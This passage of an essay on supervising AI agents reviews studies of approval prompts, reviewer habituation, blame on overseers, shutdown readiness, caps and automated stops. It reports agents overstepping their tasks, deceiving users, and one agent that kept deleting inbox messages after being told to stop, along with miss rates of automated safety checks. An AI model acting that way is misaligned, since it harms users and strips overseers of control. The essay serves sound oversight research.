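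Part of the difficulty is that a prompt may not show what is wrong. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The researchers compared four displays, each with 20 participants. The last column applies their median times to the owner's 600 requests:

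| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Time for 600 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 6.4 hours |
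| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 5.5 hours |

More information clearly helped. Rearranging it may also have helped, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than an owner who sees one bad request in a thousand.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who had to approve or refuse every action allowed 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task, and spent about eight seconds on each decision. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm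 a flight. But 35 per cent let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and the same share let it read private messages.

Another group set rules in advance and blocked even less. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control.

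An attacker who has manipulated the agent can make the reviewer's job even harder. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that were deceiving them, in nine settings that included recruitment, health care and email. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some settings. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and participants could check them easily.

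Evidence from everyday work supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), puts the change at a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small.

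Some software practitioners admit that they don't review agents' requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that inadequate review by users contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files, including 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking.

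### Reserving approval for acts that nobody can undo

Suppose that one request in 20 concerns something irreversible, such as a payment or a permanent deletion, and the owner sees only those:

| | Every request | Irreversible acts only |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 600 | 30 |
| Time available for each | 48 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Total time at five minutes each | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |

Five minutes is long enough to open an attachment or phone the employee who wants the payment. The owner would also have most of the day left for other work.

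This answers the complaint about time, but fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. In a third group of Yan's study, a model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and sent participants the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46.1 per cent of those seven, no better than the group that reviewed all 18.

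People seem to look harder when more is at stake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 per cent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Many of those rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. Still, a company could use this by showing an owner a few important decisions with the evidence she needs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

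Someone also has to decide which acts are irreversible. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, on a set that deliberately included difficult cases. The model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a rule should have blocked. If it missed the same share of the owner's 30 requests, about four irreversible acts a day would run without her seeing them. Staff can reduce this risk by classifying the tools themselves, at least for an agent with only a few. They would still miss harm that builds up over several ordinary steps, as with the auditor's file.

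### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how a person who is formally in charge of an automated system, but has little control over it, can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, when it had too little. Their control room had no direct indicator of the level and showed a misleading reading from another tank. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. Early news coverage nevertheless blamed the operators. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes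 as the whole explanation.

An owner with 600 decisions a day is in a similar position. She sees only part of what the agent has done, but the log records that she approved every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a loan company's agent, whose human reviewer checked 300 proposals a day and approved freezes on customers' accounts. It argues that the company is still responsible for the freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence of a badly designed process. The company should correct the agent's faulty grounds for proposing a freeze instead of relying on a tired person to catch each bad proposal.

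Taking decisions away from the overseer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone whose human overseer cannot select the most dangerous control options. This may prevent crashes, but it also weakens the connection between her choices and the result, and she may become a scapegoat if the drone crashes anyway.

These arguments are strong against a company that only adds an owner's name to a registry, but weaker against one whose owner can refuse to launch an agent, narrow its access and shut it down. That owner has real control even if she never reads an individual request. A company can check whether her powers work in practice by looking at how often she has used them and what happened when she did.

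### Whether companies know how to stop an agent

Someone has to know how to shut an agent down. In its 2026 AI Pulse Poll, ISACA asked how quickly organisations could halt an AI system after a security incident. The more than 3,400 respondents worked in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. Of these, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent said it would take longer.

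The poll measures what respondents know, not how long a shutdown takes. An auditor may not know the shutdown time even if an engineer at the same organisation could stop the system in a minute. The question also covered AI systems in general, and ISACA's respondents are not a random sample of organisations. On the other hand, the 32 per cent who estimated under an hour may be too optimistic. Only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Most of these estimates therefore probably come from people who have not seen regular tests.

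An hour may also be too slow, since an agent that performs ten actions a second completes 36,000 in that time, and any delay in revocation would allow more.

The poll also gives some support to the case for named owners. One respondent in five didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm. A further 28 per cent pointed to the board or executives, but few directors could switch off an expense agent at night.

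### Stops that the owner sets in advance

An automatic stop works even when nobody is awake, and the simplest kind is a cap. If the expense agent normally files 40 claims a day, its owner could limit it to 60, after which it has to wait for her. A faulty or manipulated agent could then file at most 60 claims that day, even if nobody noticed the problem. She could also limit the total value of claims or the hours in which the agent works.

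The expense service, or some other program the agent can't change, has to enforce the cap. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Some systems also stop an agent when there are signs of trouble. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the automated check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user what to do. If it is running where nobody can answer, the process ends.

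This stop can come too late, because the check sometimes misses a dangerous action. In an early evaluation, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three dangerous actions gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43 per cent.

The check also raised false alarms, blocking 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent that took only harmless actions would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average. An owner whose agents keep stopping for no good reason may raise the limit until it no longer protects her.

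Caps and alarms do little against a single disastrous act, such as the deletion at PocketOS. But an owner has time to think when she chooses the limits, and they give her control over thousands of actions she could never review.

### Tests that would settle the question

A timed shutdown drill would show whether an owner can stop an agent. The company would run a harmless test agent that starts to break a rule at an unexpected hour, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday. It would record when the alarm sounded, when the owner answered, when she decided to act, and when the last service stopped accepting the agent's calls. It should repeat the drill while she is on holiday, to test her deputy.

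A drill for stopping an agent should use an ambiguous alarm. If everyone knows that the agent must stop, the drill tests only how fast people react, not whether they recognise a reason to act. OpenAI's staff received a warning on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, and let the run continue.

Companies could test whether owners catch dangerous requests by adding harmless imitations to their real approval queues. They would vary the number of ordinary requests between 30 and 600 a day, and count how many imitations owners refused and how many ordinary requests they blocked. If owners caught most of the imitations at 30 requests a day, the case for requiring approval only for irreversible acts would be much stronger. If they missed most of them even at that rate, companies would need to block irreversible acts or make them reversible.

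The supporters' central claim is that an owner will limit an agent's access because she has to answer for it. The experiments above did not test this, since none compared agents that had owners with agents that did not. A large company could test it by randomly assigning half of its new agents to named owners who can restrict the agents' access and stop them, and leaving the rest with a department. After six months, it could compare the two groups' unused permissions, forgotten agents and incidents.
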